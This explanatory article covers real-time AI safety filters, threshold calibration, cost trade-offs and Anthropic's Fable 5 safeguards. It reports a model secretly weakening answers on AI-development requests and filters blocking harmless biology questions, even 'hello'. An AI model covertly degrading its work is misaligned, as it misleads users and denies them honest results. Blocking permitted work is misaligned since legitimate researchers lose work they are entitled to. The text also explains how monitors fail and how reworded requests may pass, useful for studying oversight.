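# Irreversible filtering decisions by AI monitors when the data change

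## What a real-time filter does and which of its decisions are final

A real-time filter is an automated system that scores every item in a stream and immediately passes or blocks it, before any person has looked at it. A machine-learning model produces the score, and the filter compares it with a fixed number, the threshold, to make the decision. Operators normally choose the threshold using a sample of past data. If the stream or the model later changes, the same threshold can block far more or far less than they intended, and some of the resulting errors cannot be undone.

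Filters of this kind are used in very different fields. Safety filters on language models look for requests for help with weapons, computer intrusion and similar harms, and for answers that provide it. Triggers at particle colliders select the small fraction of collisions that physicists will record and study. Automated moderation on online platforms removes posts that a model scores as likely violations of the platform's rules.

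A filter's targets are the items it should single out. A safety filter is meant to block its targets, which are harmful requests. A collider trigger is meant to keep its targets, which are rare and interesting collisions, and discard the rest. For both, a miss is a target that scored below the threshold, and a false alarm is an ordinary item that scored at or above it.

### From arrival to decision

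*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how an activation probe screens requests to Gemini, Google's language model. A request arrives as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, takes these hidden states as input and returns one score for the whole request. If the score is above a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure, such as a refusal, instead of continuing with the answer.

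A filter can also screen the answer while the model is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The filter produces a new score after every token and stops the answer once a score exceeds the threshold. The stop is final, so the highest score anywhere in the answer determines the outcome, and a single abnormally high score can cut off a harmless reply. To make this less likely, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained their probes on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens.

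Some systems check part of their traffic twice. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that uses little compute screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate classifier, and only the larger one could refuse. But a model also does this second check, and its decision takes effect immediately.

The data arrive too fast and in too great a volume for people to do this filtering. The extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which shut down for upgrades at the end of June 2026, according to Popular Science's *Farewell, atom-smashing Large Hadron Collider*. The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives a rate of up to 30 million collisions a second. At CMS, one of the LHC's detectors, the first stage of the trigger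 had about four microseconds to decide because the memory on the detector could not hold the data any longer, as the magazine CERN Courier explained. The physicist Strassler (2011) pointed out that no human committee could do the selecting.

Chat requests arrive more slowly, but having people review each one is still impractical. At 30 seconds per request, one reviewer would need more than 8,300 hours to check a million requests, or about four years of full-time work. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the backlog, but every user would still have to wait for a reviewer before getting an answer that the model could have started within seconds. Requiring a moderator to approve every post before it appeared would delay a platform's users in the same way.

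Even a machine reviewer can be too expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, which are themselves language models, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. A probe adds far less computation because it uses hidden states that the model has already computed.

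### Error rates, ranking and shift

Write *s(x)* for the score of an item *x* and *T* for the threshold. The filter acts whenever *s(x)* ≥ *T*. Two conditional probabilities describe how well it does so:

- true-positive rate = P(*s(x)* ≥ *T*, given that *x* is a target)
- false-positive rate = P(*s(x)* ≥ *T*, given that *x* is not a target)

A filter's operating point is its true-positive rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold can never increase either rate, and lowering it can never decrease either, so moving the threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. Many operators therefore choose a false-positive rate and accept the true-positive rate that comes with it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study probes with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. Cunningham and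 colleagues aimed to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. A frozen threshold is one that the operator sets once in this way and then doesn't change.

Both rates depend on what counts as a target, and people disagree about that. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a filter for biology questions on the company's model Claude Fable 5. The filter blocks clearly harmful requests and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. A scientist who needs to grow a pathogen for a live vaccine would call a block on her question a false alarm, but Anthropic counts it as a correct hit. By its definition, only blocks in the safety margin or beyond it are errors. Two false-positive rates are comparable only if the people who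 measured them defined a target in the same way.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common summary of a filter's quality that does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every target scores above every non-target, and 0.5 means that the scores rank targets above non-targets no better than chance.

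The AUROC can stay perfect while the filter starts making mistakes. Suppose three harmless requests score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, two harmful ones score 0.60 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.50. The filter makes no mistakes. If an update to the language model then adds 0.25 to every score, the order of the requests doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1, but the third harmless request now scores 0.55 and the filter blocks it. The false-positive rate has gone from zero to one in three. Shire and Kim argue more generally that a uniform shift in the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but can still push harmless prompts over the threshold.

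Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which the operator calibrated the filter and the data it now receives. The users or their requests may have changed. For instance, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on very long ones. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the prompts stay the same but the language model under the probe changes, which alters the hidden states and therefore the scores.

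After a shift, a filter may fail closed, blocking much more than its operator intended, or fail open, letting much more through. Shire and Kim define a frozen threshold as having failed closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as having failed open when that rate falls to half or less. These cut-offs are a convention and concern only harmless prompts. Finding out how many harmful prompts now get through also requires measuring the true-positive rate, which takes labelled harmful examples.

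### A million requests

Suppose 1,000,000 requests reach a safety filter and 100 of them are harmful. The filter has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 requests that the filter blocks, 90 are harmful, a precision of 0.89%, or about one in 112. The other 9,999 blocks affect people who made harmless requests. The filter lets through ten harmful requests and almost 990,000 harmless ones.

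The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of targets in the whole stream, which here is one in 10,000. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is also tiny. If 1% of requests in the stream were harmful, the same filter would block 9,000 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to about 48% with no change to the model or threshold. Many test sets are half harmful, so precision measured on them gives little idea of precision in service.

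Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The filter in the example decides correctly in 98.999% of cases, but a filter that blocked nothing would be correct in 99.99%.

Language-model developers now aim for false-positive rates much lower than 1%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues later ran an improved system in shadow mode, where it scored real traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. If that million contained 100 harmful requests and the system flagged all of them, four out of five flags would still fall on harmless requests. The figure of 100 is invented, and the flag rate alone does not show how many flagged requests were harmful.

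### What makes a decision final

People call a filter's decision irreversible for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The decision may destroy the item, have a consequence that nobody can undo, or remove the chance to find out what the item was.

Collider triggers permanently delete the data they reject. At CMS, the collisions that the trigger did not select were "discarded and cannot be recovered later", according to CERN Courier (2011), so neither an appeal nor better software can undo a wrong rejection. Only this kind of mistake is final. If the trigger keeps an uninteresting collision, the data take up storage, but physicists can delete them later.

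A dangerous answer cannot be recalled once it has been delivered. The decisions to let through the ten harmful requests in the example are final in this way. The operator may keep a full record of the requests and close the accounts involved, but the users still have the text. Filters that screen an answer as it appears can leave a smaller version of the same problem. In *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, Anthropic warns that a refusal may arrive after part of an answer has been sent, and asks them to discard that part. Even if their program does this, a person who wanted the text may already have copied it, so the timing of the stop matters a good deal. During Sharma and colleagues' tests, a software flaw let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an output.

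The lost label is easier to overlook. An item's label is the true answer to whether it was a target, and operators need labels to learn how often the filter errs. Blocking an item often prevents the events that would have revealed its label. In lecture slides on the CMS trigger, Schwick warns physicists that "you can only study events which the trigger has accepted". CMS therefore also kept a small random sample of collisions to see what the trigger would have done with them.

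A blocked chat request is often final only in this last sense. The user still has the text and can send it again, and the consequence is usually mild. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of its Opus models, the system by default re-runs many blocked requests on a less capable model and notifies the user of the switch. The user can also edit the message and try again. The system does not re-run requests for the model's internal reasoning, though a reworded version may succeed.

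When a filter blocks a request, the operator never sees the answer the stronger model would have given or what the user would have done with it. An operator who has stored the request can read it later and judge whether the block was right. In a dual-use field, the text may not be enough to decide, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same sentence. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its filters, so it does get labels for some blocked requests. These are unlikely to be a representative sample, because many harmless users will rephrase their request instead of reporting the block, and malicious users have good reason to report correct blocks as mistakes.

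Users also can't report a filter's decision unless they know it happened. Fortune (2026) described the protests that followed the launch of Fable 5, when readers of its safety document noticed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. A user who received a weakened answer had no reason to suspect a filter, so they could not contest or report the decision. Anthropic's guide for programmers now lists this subject as a category in which refusals are openly announced.

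Platform moderation falls in between. If the platform keeps a copy of a removed post, a moderator can restore it, and the author can appeal and present arguments about the label. It is harder to reach the readers who would have seen the post on the day it went up, and this matters much more for a flood warning than for a holiday photograph.

Delay can make a blocked chat request harmful in the same way. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco Talos, a security company's research group, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper defenders responding to an attack in progress. His employer sells security services and has an interest in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can set off its filter against computer attacks. By the time a defender gets through on the third attempt, or makes do with a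 weaker model, he may have lost control of the machine he was trying to protect.

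## Weighing a missed event against a false alarm

A false alarm harms the defender who loses a machine while a filter turns him away, and a miss harms the victims of an attacker whom the filter lets through. Any threshold trades these harms against each other, even if the operator never writes either of them down. Decision theory has a short rule for choosing the threshold, but it needs numbers that operators of safety filters rarely have. Many operators limit false alarms directly instead, and some have made each one less harmful by replacing the block with a milder action.

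### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is a target, given everything the filter can see of it. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the item is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Passing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap as passing when

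(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

block when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should block anything that is at least 50% likely to be a target. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so the operator should block a request even when the odds are 10,000 to 1 that it is harmless. If the false alarm then becomes a tenth as bad, perhaps because the user gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, the cut-off drops to 0.1/10,000.1, or one in 100,001.

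Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a filter is bad. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, only one in 112 blocked requests was harmful. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that is still almost 90 times the probability needed to justify a block.

The same example shows what cheaper false alarms do to the total bill. The table counts a miss as 10,000 units throughout.

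| | A false alarm costs 1 | A false alarm costs 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the filter | 109,999 | 101,000 |
| Block everything | 999,900 | 99,990 |

When a false alarm has a loss of 1, the filter is by far the best of the three policies. When the loss is 0.1, blocking all one million requests gives a slightly lower total loss than using the filter. Ten of the 989,911 requests that the filter passes are harmful, or about one in 99,000, which is just above the new cut-off for blocking. A lower threshold on the same filter might do better than both policies. Still, an operator could reasonably block a whole subject if misses are very harmful and each block does little damage.

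### Scores, probabilities and the base rate

The rule applies to probabilities, and a filter's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 2% of the items with a score of 0.02 are targets. Many classifiers learn from data with a far higher proportion of targets than the stream contains, and their scores reflect that proportion. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, trained their classifiers on synthetic examples and on harmless data from contractors, with none of the harmless data taken from production traffic.

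Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Let L be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common a score is among targets than among non-targets, and let π again be the base rate. Then

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

Suppose a classifier is trained on a mixture in which half the requests are harmful. It gives a request a score of 0.99, which is the correct probability of harm for that mixture. The likelihood ratio is 99, so in a stream where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the probability that this request is harmful is only about 1%.

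The base rate also determines how much evidence the filter needs. Rewritten in terms of L, the cost rule is to block when

L ≥ (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the filter should block any request with a likelihood ratio of about 1 or higher. A ratio of 1 means there is no evidence either way. If only one request in a million is harmful, the ratio has to reach about 100.

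Nobody knows the base rate of attempts to get help with biological weapons. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so the number of attempts a filter catches probably underestimates the total. Calibration is also hard to check when probabilities are very small. If each item has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, reviewers would have to label 100,000 items to expect ten harmful ones.

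### A budget for false alarms

Operators can avoid these estimates by fixing the highest false-positive rate they will accept and looking for the filter that catches the most targets within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out its theory in the 1930s. They proved that no test with the same false-positive rate catches more targets than one that acts when the likelihood ratio is high enough. The filter's score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because any score that rises with the likelihood ratio puts the items in the same order.

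A false-alarm budget is practical because harmless examples are plentiful. An operator can set the threshold from a sample of ordinary traffic, without estimating how common attacks are or how much harm they would do. The 0.1% target that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat is one such budget. It is also easy to explain, since it means the filter will flag about a thousand of every million harmless requests.

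Even so, a budget commits the operator to a view about costs. At the threshold, the two sides of the cost rule are equal, so the implied cost ratio is

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / (π × L)

Suppose a borderline score is 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the operator is treating a miss as about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a million is harmful, the same budget implies a ratio of about 20,000. An operator who finds either figure absurd has a reason to change the budget, or at least to learn more about the base rate. If attacks become ten times as common, the cost rule lowers the threshold, while a fixed budget leaves it unchanged.

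Some operators choose what share of targets to catch and accept the false alarms that follow. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the first stage of their two-stage cascade, setting its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal tests. They could accept the extra flags because the first stage never refuses anything.

### If nobody agrees on the cost of a catastrophe

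The 10,000-to-1 ratio of harm from a missed event to harm from a false alarm is invented, and a critic can fairly object that no better figure exists. The relevant quantity is the expected harm from letting one more harmful request through, which is much smaller than the harm from a biological attack because most attempts would fail anyway. Estimating it requires knowing how likely the person is to succeed, how much the model's answer adds to what they could find elsewhere, and how many people would suffer. Experts could differ on each of these by a factor of ten or more.

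The developers are uncertain as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Claude Mythos 5, concludes that the underlying model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. But Anthropic found this much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

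If a missed event were treated as infinitely bad, the cut-off would be zero, and the operator would have to block every request that had any chance of being harmful. Anyone who releases a capable model has accepted some risk of a miss, and so has treated a miss as only finitely bad.

The rule is more useful for working out what trade-off a given threshold implies. Suppose one in a million requests in some group is harmful, and each wrong block wastes ten minutes of a user's time. Blocking the group then loses roughly 80 years of full-time work for every harmful request it stops. People can argue about whether an average miss of that kind is worse than that loss. If the filter instead hands the request to a weaker model and the user loses only one minute, the loss falls to about eight years. Given the objection, operators can't claim that the rule produces the right threshold, but they can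 still use it to find thresholds that nobody would defend.

Disagreement about the relative harm of a missed event and a false alarm also matters more for some requests than for others. Two people whose estimates differ a hundredfold will both block a request for a weapon recipe and allow a question about photosynthesis. But they will disagree about many virology requests, which fall between their two cut-offs.

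False alarms and misses usually harm different people, but the operator chooses for both groups. An operator might underrate misses because they harm strangers, or overrate them because one disaster could ruin the company. Adding up the harm can also hide how it is distributed. A hundred users who each lose one answer will hardly notice, but one researcher who loses a hundred answers may have to give up the tool.

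### Between passing and blocking

The calculation changes if the filter can do something other than pass or block an item, such as delay it, quarantine it until someone has looked at it, send it to a better classifier, or route the request to a weaker model.

The classic treatment is the reject rule of the engineer C. K. Chow. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the option of declining to decide to his 1957 work. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for declining, the classifier should decide only when its most probable answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, that threshold is 90%. With two possible answers, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so declining is never worthwhile once d reaches one half.

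Suppose the filter can also refer an item to someone who will decide it correctly, and let r be the loss from a referral. The filter should then pass the item when p is at most r / c_FN, block it when p is at least 1 − r / c_FP, and refer everything in between. If the loss is 10,000 for a miss (c_FN), 1 for a false alarm (c_FP) and 0.1 for a referral, the filter would pass items below one in 100,000 and block only those above 90%. It would refer nearly all the items it would otherwise have blocked, because most of those blocks would have been false alarms and a referral has a tenth of the loss of a false alarm.

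r seldom stays small. One person would need about 84 hours to read the 10,089 blocked requests from the earlier example at 30 seconds each. That delay might be tolerable for messages in quarantine, but not for live chat or a collider trigger.

Referral also helps only if the items the filter is unsure about are the ones it would get wrong. A dangerous request that scores as clearly harmless will never reach the reviewer. Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that declines the items it would get wrong before any others. An ideal classifier that is right 90% of the time could decline 10% of its items and make no mistakes on the rest. Real classifiers fall short, partly because they make some errors with high confidence and partly because some items are ambiguous to any observer. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration did little to close this gap, because it rarely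 changed the order of the items.

Handing a request to a weaker model differs from referral because nobody finds out whether it was harmful. The user simply gets a less capable answer. This costs a harmless user something, say d, and a harmful user may still get some help, which costs m. Here is one set of invented costs:

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass to the strong model | 0 | 10,000 |
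| Hand to the weaker model | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Block | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the actions in pairs gives two cut-offs:

- hand over instead of passing when p ≥ d / (d + c_FN − m)
- block instead of handing over when p ≥ (c_FP − d) / (c_FP − d + m)

With the costs in the table, the filter should pass a request if the probability that it is harmful is below about 1 in 90,000, hand it to the weaker model if the probability is between that and about 1 in 1,100, and block it if the probability is higher. Without the weaker model, the filter should block requests above a single cut-off of 1 in 10,001 and pass the rest. Adding the weaker model therefore makes the filter intervene on more requests but block fewer.

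The weaker model is worth having only if d / c_FP + m / c_FN is less than 1. In the example, the sum is 0.2. If the weaker model were 90% as dangerous as the strong one, the sum would be 1 and the middle range would disappear. A fallback model must be good enough to satisfy harmless users but much less useful to an attacker than the strong one, and these aims conflict.

### Refusals and computing costs in the Constitutional Classifiers

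The form of referral that can work in real time is sending the case to a better classifier. A needless escalation uses only a little computation. In the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, an activation probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, or about 110 requests for every one that the system refused. The Gemini probes can be part of a similar cascade.

Anthropic has built several versions of these Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues started with a prototype that refused far more requests than its successors. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems on production traffic. All the figures come from the company's own researchers.

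| System | Refusals per million requests | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 380 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 360 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 500 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline comparison shows a nearly eightfold fall, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to the newest system's 0.05%, but this is less impressive than it looks. The 0.38% figure came from classifiers trained on a different set of rules, so the two papers did not measure quite the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The newest system cut that by just under a third, but it refused almost 40% more than the two-stage cascade.

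The large and consistent improvement is in computation, which fell to about one twenty-eighth of what the older design used. Computation belongs in the trade-off too, because every request requires it, harmless or not. An operator might sensibly accept 140 extra refusals per million in return for cutting the cascade's computation to an eighth, particularly if the savings make it practical to check all traffic.

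Differences of a few hundred refusals per million may also have other causes. The systems protected different Claude models, and the newest system ran on traffic from December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but both refused less than that in production. The rate an operator chooses on one collection of conversations only approximates the rate users will experience.

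### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic was unusually open about preferring false alarms to missed events when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters lifted, was for a small group of vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic described filters for computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In the company's own apps, a request that set off a filter went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Programmers using the model through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had arranged a fallback.

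Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow filter because it feared well-resourced attackers and the new model was better at real scientific work. In one test, the model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that "most" requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Two months later, it wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

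Anthropic's explanation follows the cost rule closely. The company expected the filter to frustrate legitimate biologists but thought that misuse could be catastrophic, and the fallback made each false alarm less harmful than a refusal. Whether this was a good trade depends on the alternative. Anthropic compared it with holding the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter, which would have kept the model from people outside biology too. A biologist could reply that the company chose its own release date, and that a better filter was a third possibility.

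Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure is based on early data and covers all users and filters together. The share of requests that triggered the safeguards can be very different. One false alarm can affect a whole conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back. The old request may set off the filter again after that change.

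Biologists can fare much worse than the 5% average. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* describes immunologist Derya Unutmaz's complaint that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute in the Gates Foundation, reported switches on the first turn of nearly every session on his account. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his bug report, which describes a session whose only input was "hello!". According to the help page, the filters also read stored memory, files and search results, which might explain some puzzling blocks, though Famulare said his involved no files or tool calls. These individual reports cannot establish a rate, but they show how heavily false alarms can fall on a few people.

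*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports higher rates from outside testers using their own questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and security questions. These results are consistent with Anthropic's 5%, because tests contain many more science questions than ordinary conversations do.

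Vals AI's results also give a rough idea of how much the fallback helped. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The weaker model was nearly as good on questions of this kind, so a false alarm did little harm. It would do much more harm to a biologist with a problem that only the stronger model could solve.

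The filter on cutting-edge AI development, which at first weakened answers without telling the user, was much narrower. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Yet the filter provoked some of the angriest criticism of the launch. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

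Anthropic's hidden filter reduced the number of false alarms but made each one worse. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. This defence had some logic, but a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or try another model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it.

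Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Requests in this category would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in biology. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

The biology filter stayed broad for longer. In August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules that define permitted and restricted biology, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

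Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic was promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. This is probably the August improvement rather than a further cut. Some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session in computer security. False alarms evidently had a commercial cost for Anthropic too. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

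The choice of fallback model affects where the filter is needed. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks it worries about, so it gave Opus 5 no biology fallback. The later Opus 5.5 is more capable and has a biology filter similar to Fable 5's, with Opus 5 as the fallback. Anthropic also lets life-science organisations apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. Verification lowers the base rate of harmful requests, because a vetted laboratory is less likely to send one than an anonymous account. Under the cost rule, the same question from a vetted laboratory therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a block.

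Neither the August announcement nor the help page gives a miss rate for the biology filter, before or after the retraining. Anthropic said only that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, including any that were correct. Anthropic attributes the fall to a classifier that better distinguishes benign from dual-use questions, which could reduce false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through. But a classifier that was just less strict could produce the same figure while letting more dangerous requests reach the stronger model.

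## How a threshold is calibrated and frozen, and how a shift moves its error rates

After choosing a false-alarm budget, an operator has to find the score at which the filter should block. The usual method needs only a sorted list of scores from a sample of harmless items. The resulting threshold is an estimate with a wide margin of error, and it holds only for the kind of data and the scoring model that produced the list.

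### The quantile rule

To calibrate a threshold, the operator scores a sample of harmless items, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold where the chosen share of them lies at or above it. With 1,000 items and a budget of 1%, that is the tenth-highest score. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, study filters that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They write the rule as

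T = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

where C is the calibration sample, α is the budget, and Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of the sample does not exceed.

The calibration examples must be new to the model. A classifier tends to score harmless examples from its training set lower than new ones, so a threshold set on training examples would be too low.

Each calibration item must also be the whole unit the filter decides on. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues stop an answer if any token in it scores too high, so the operator has to calibrate on the highest score in each answer. A threshold that only 1% of individual tokens reach would stop far more than 1% of answers.

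Some models give many items the same score, so there may be no threshold that matches the budget exactly. Shire and Kim set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of the harmless sample reaches. If no score qualifies, they set the threshold to infinity, and the filter never acts.

Even with proper calibration, the filter will probably not flag exactly 1% of harmless traffic, because the sample may by chance contain too many or too few high-scoring items. If the items are independent draws from that traffic and ties are rare, the true false-positive rate of a threshold set at the k-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The table shows the range that contains this rate with 95% probability for a 1% budget.

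| Harmless items | Threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|
| 200 | second-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | tenth-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | fiftieth-highest score | 0.7% to 1.3% |

Two operators who follow the same rule with 1,000 items each could therefore end up with filters whose false alarm rates differ threefold. Shire and Kim calibrated on 1,000 prompts in one part of their study and 5,000 in the other. They repeated the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times to average out the random variation between splits.

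### A threshold with a guarantee

The quantile rule gives about the right false-positive rate on average, so the true rate exceeds the limit almost half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with a limit of 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate under the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

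Their remedy is to use a higher score from the same sorted list. Let q be the score that a share α of all harmless traffic reaches. The filter exceeds its budget only if its threshold is below q, and the k-th highest calibration score is below q only if fewer than k of the n calibration items reach q. Each item reaches q with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

P(true rate > α) = the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

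C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The operator picks the largest k for which this probability is acceptably small. With 1,000 items and a 1% budget, the probability of exceeding the budget is 46% for the tenth-highest score, 6.6% for the sixth-highest and 2.9% for the fifth-highest. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying under 1% should therefore use the fifth-highest score.

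Small samples can't support this guarantee. Even the highest score in the sample, the safest threshold available, is too low if none of the n items reaches q, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. For 95% confidence, n must be at least 59 for a 5% budget, 299 for a 1% budget, and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget, which Cunningham and colleagues chose. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated some thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. That sample is large enough to guarantee a 5% budget but not a 1% budget.

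The guarantee holds for any scoring model, including a bad one, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that it requires no minimum amount of training data. But it covers only false positives, so a model that assigned scores at random could have a threshold with a guaranteed 1% false-positive rate and catch only about 1% of the targets. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, applies the method to problems with more than two classes by setting a series of thresholds for categories in order of severity.

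Mistakes in the labels of the calibration sample push the threshold up. Suppose a sample of 1,000 supposedly harmless requests includes five harmful ones, all scoring near the top. A threshold set at the tenth-highest score is then at the fifth-highest score among the truly harmless requests, and the filter will miss more harmful requests than its operator intended. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the rule of Tong and colleagues sets the threshold too high when labels are wrong in this way, and corrects it by choosing a lower score from the sample. Calibration sets taken from real chat logs probably contain such mistakes, since some users do send harmful requests.

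Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is also limited by its assumption that the items in each class are independent and come from one distribution. A thousand prompts from fifty users contain less information than a thousand prompts from a thousand users, so the formula understates the uncertainty. The guarantee also does not cover future harmless traffic that differs from the sample.

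### Reasons to freeze a threshold

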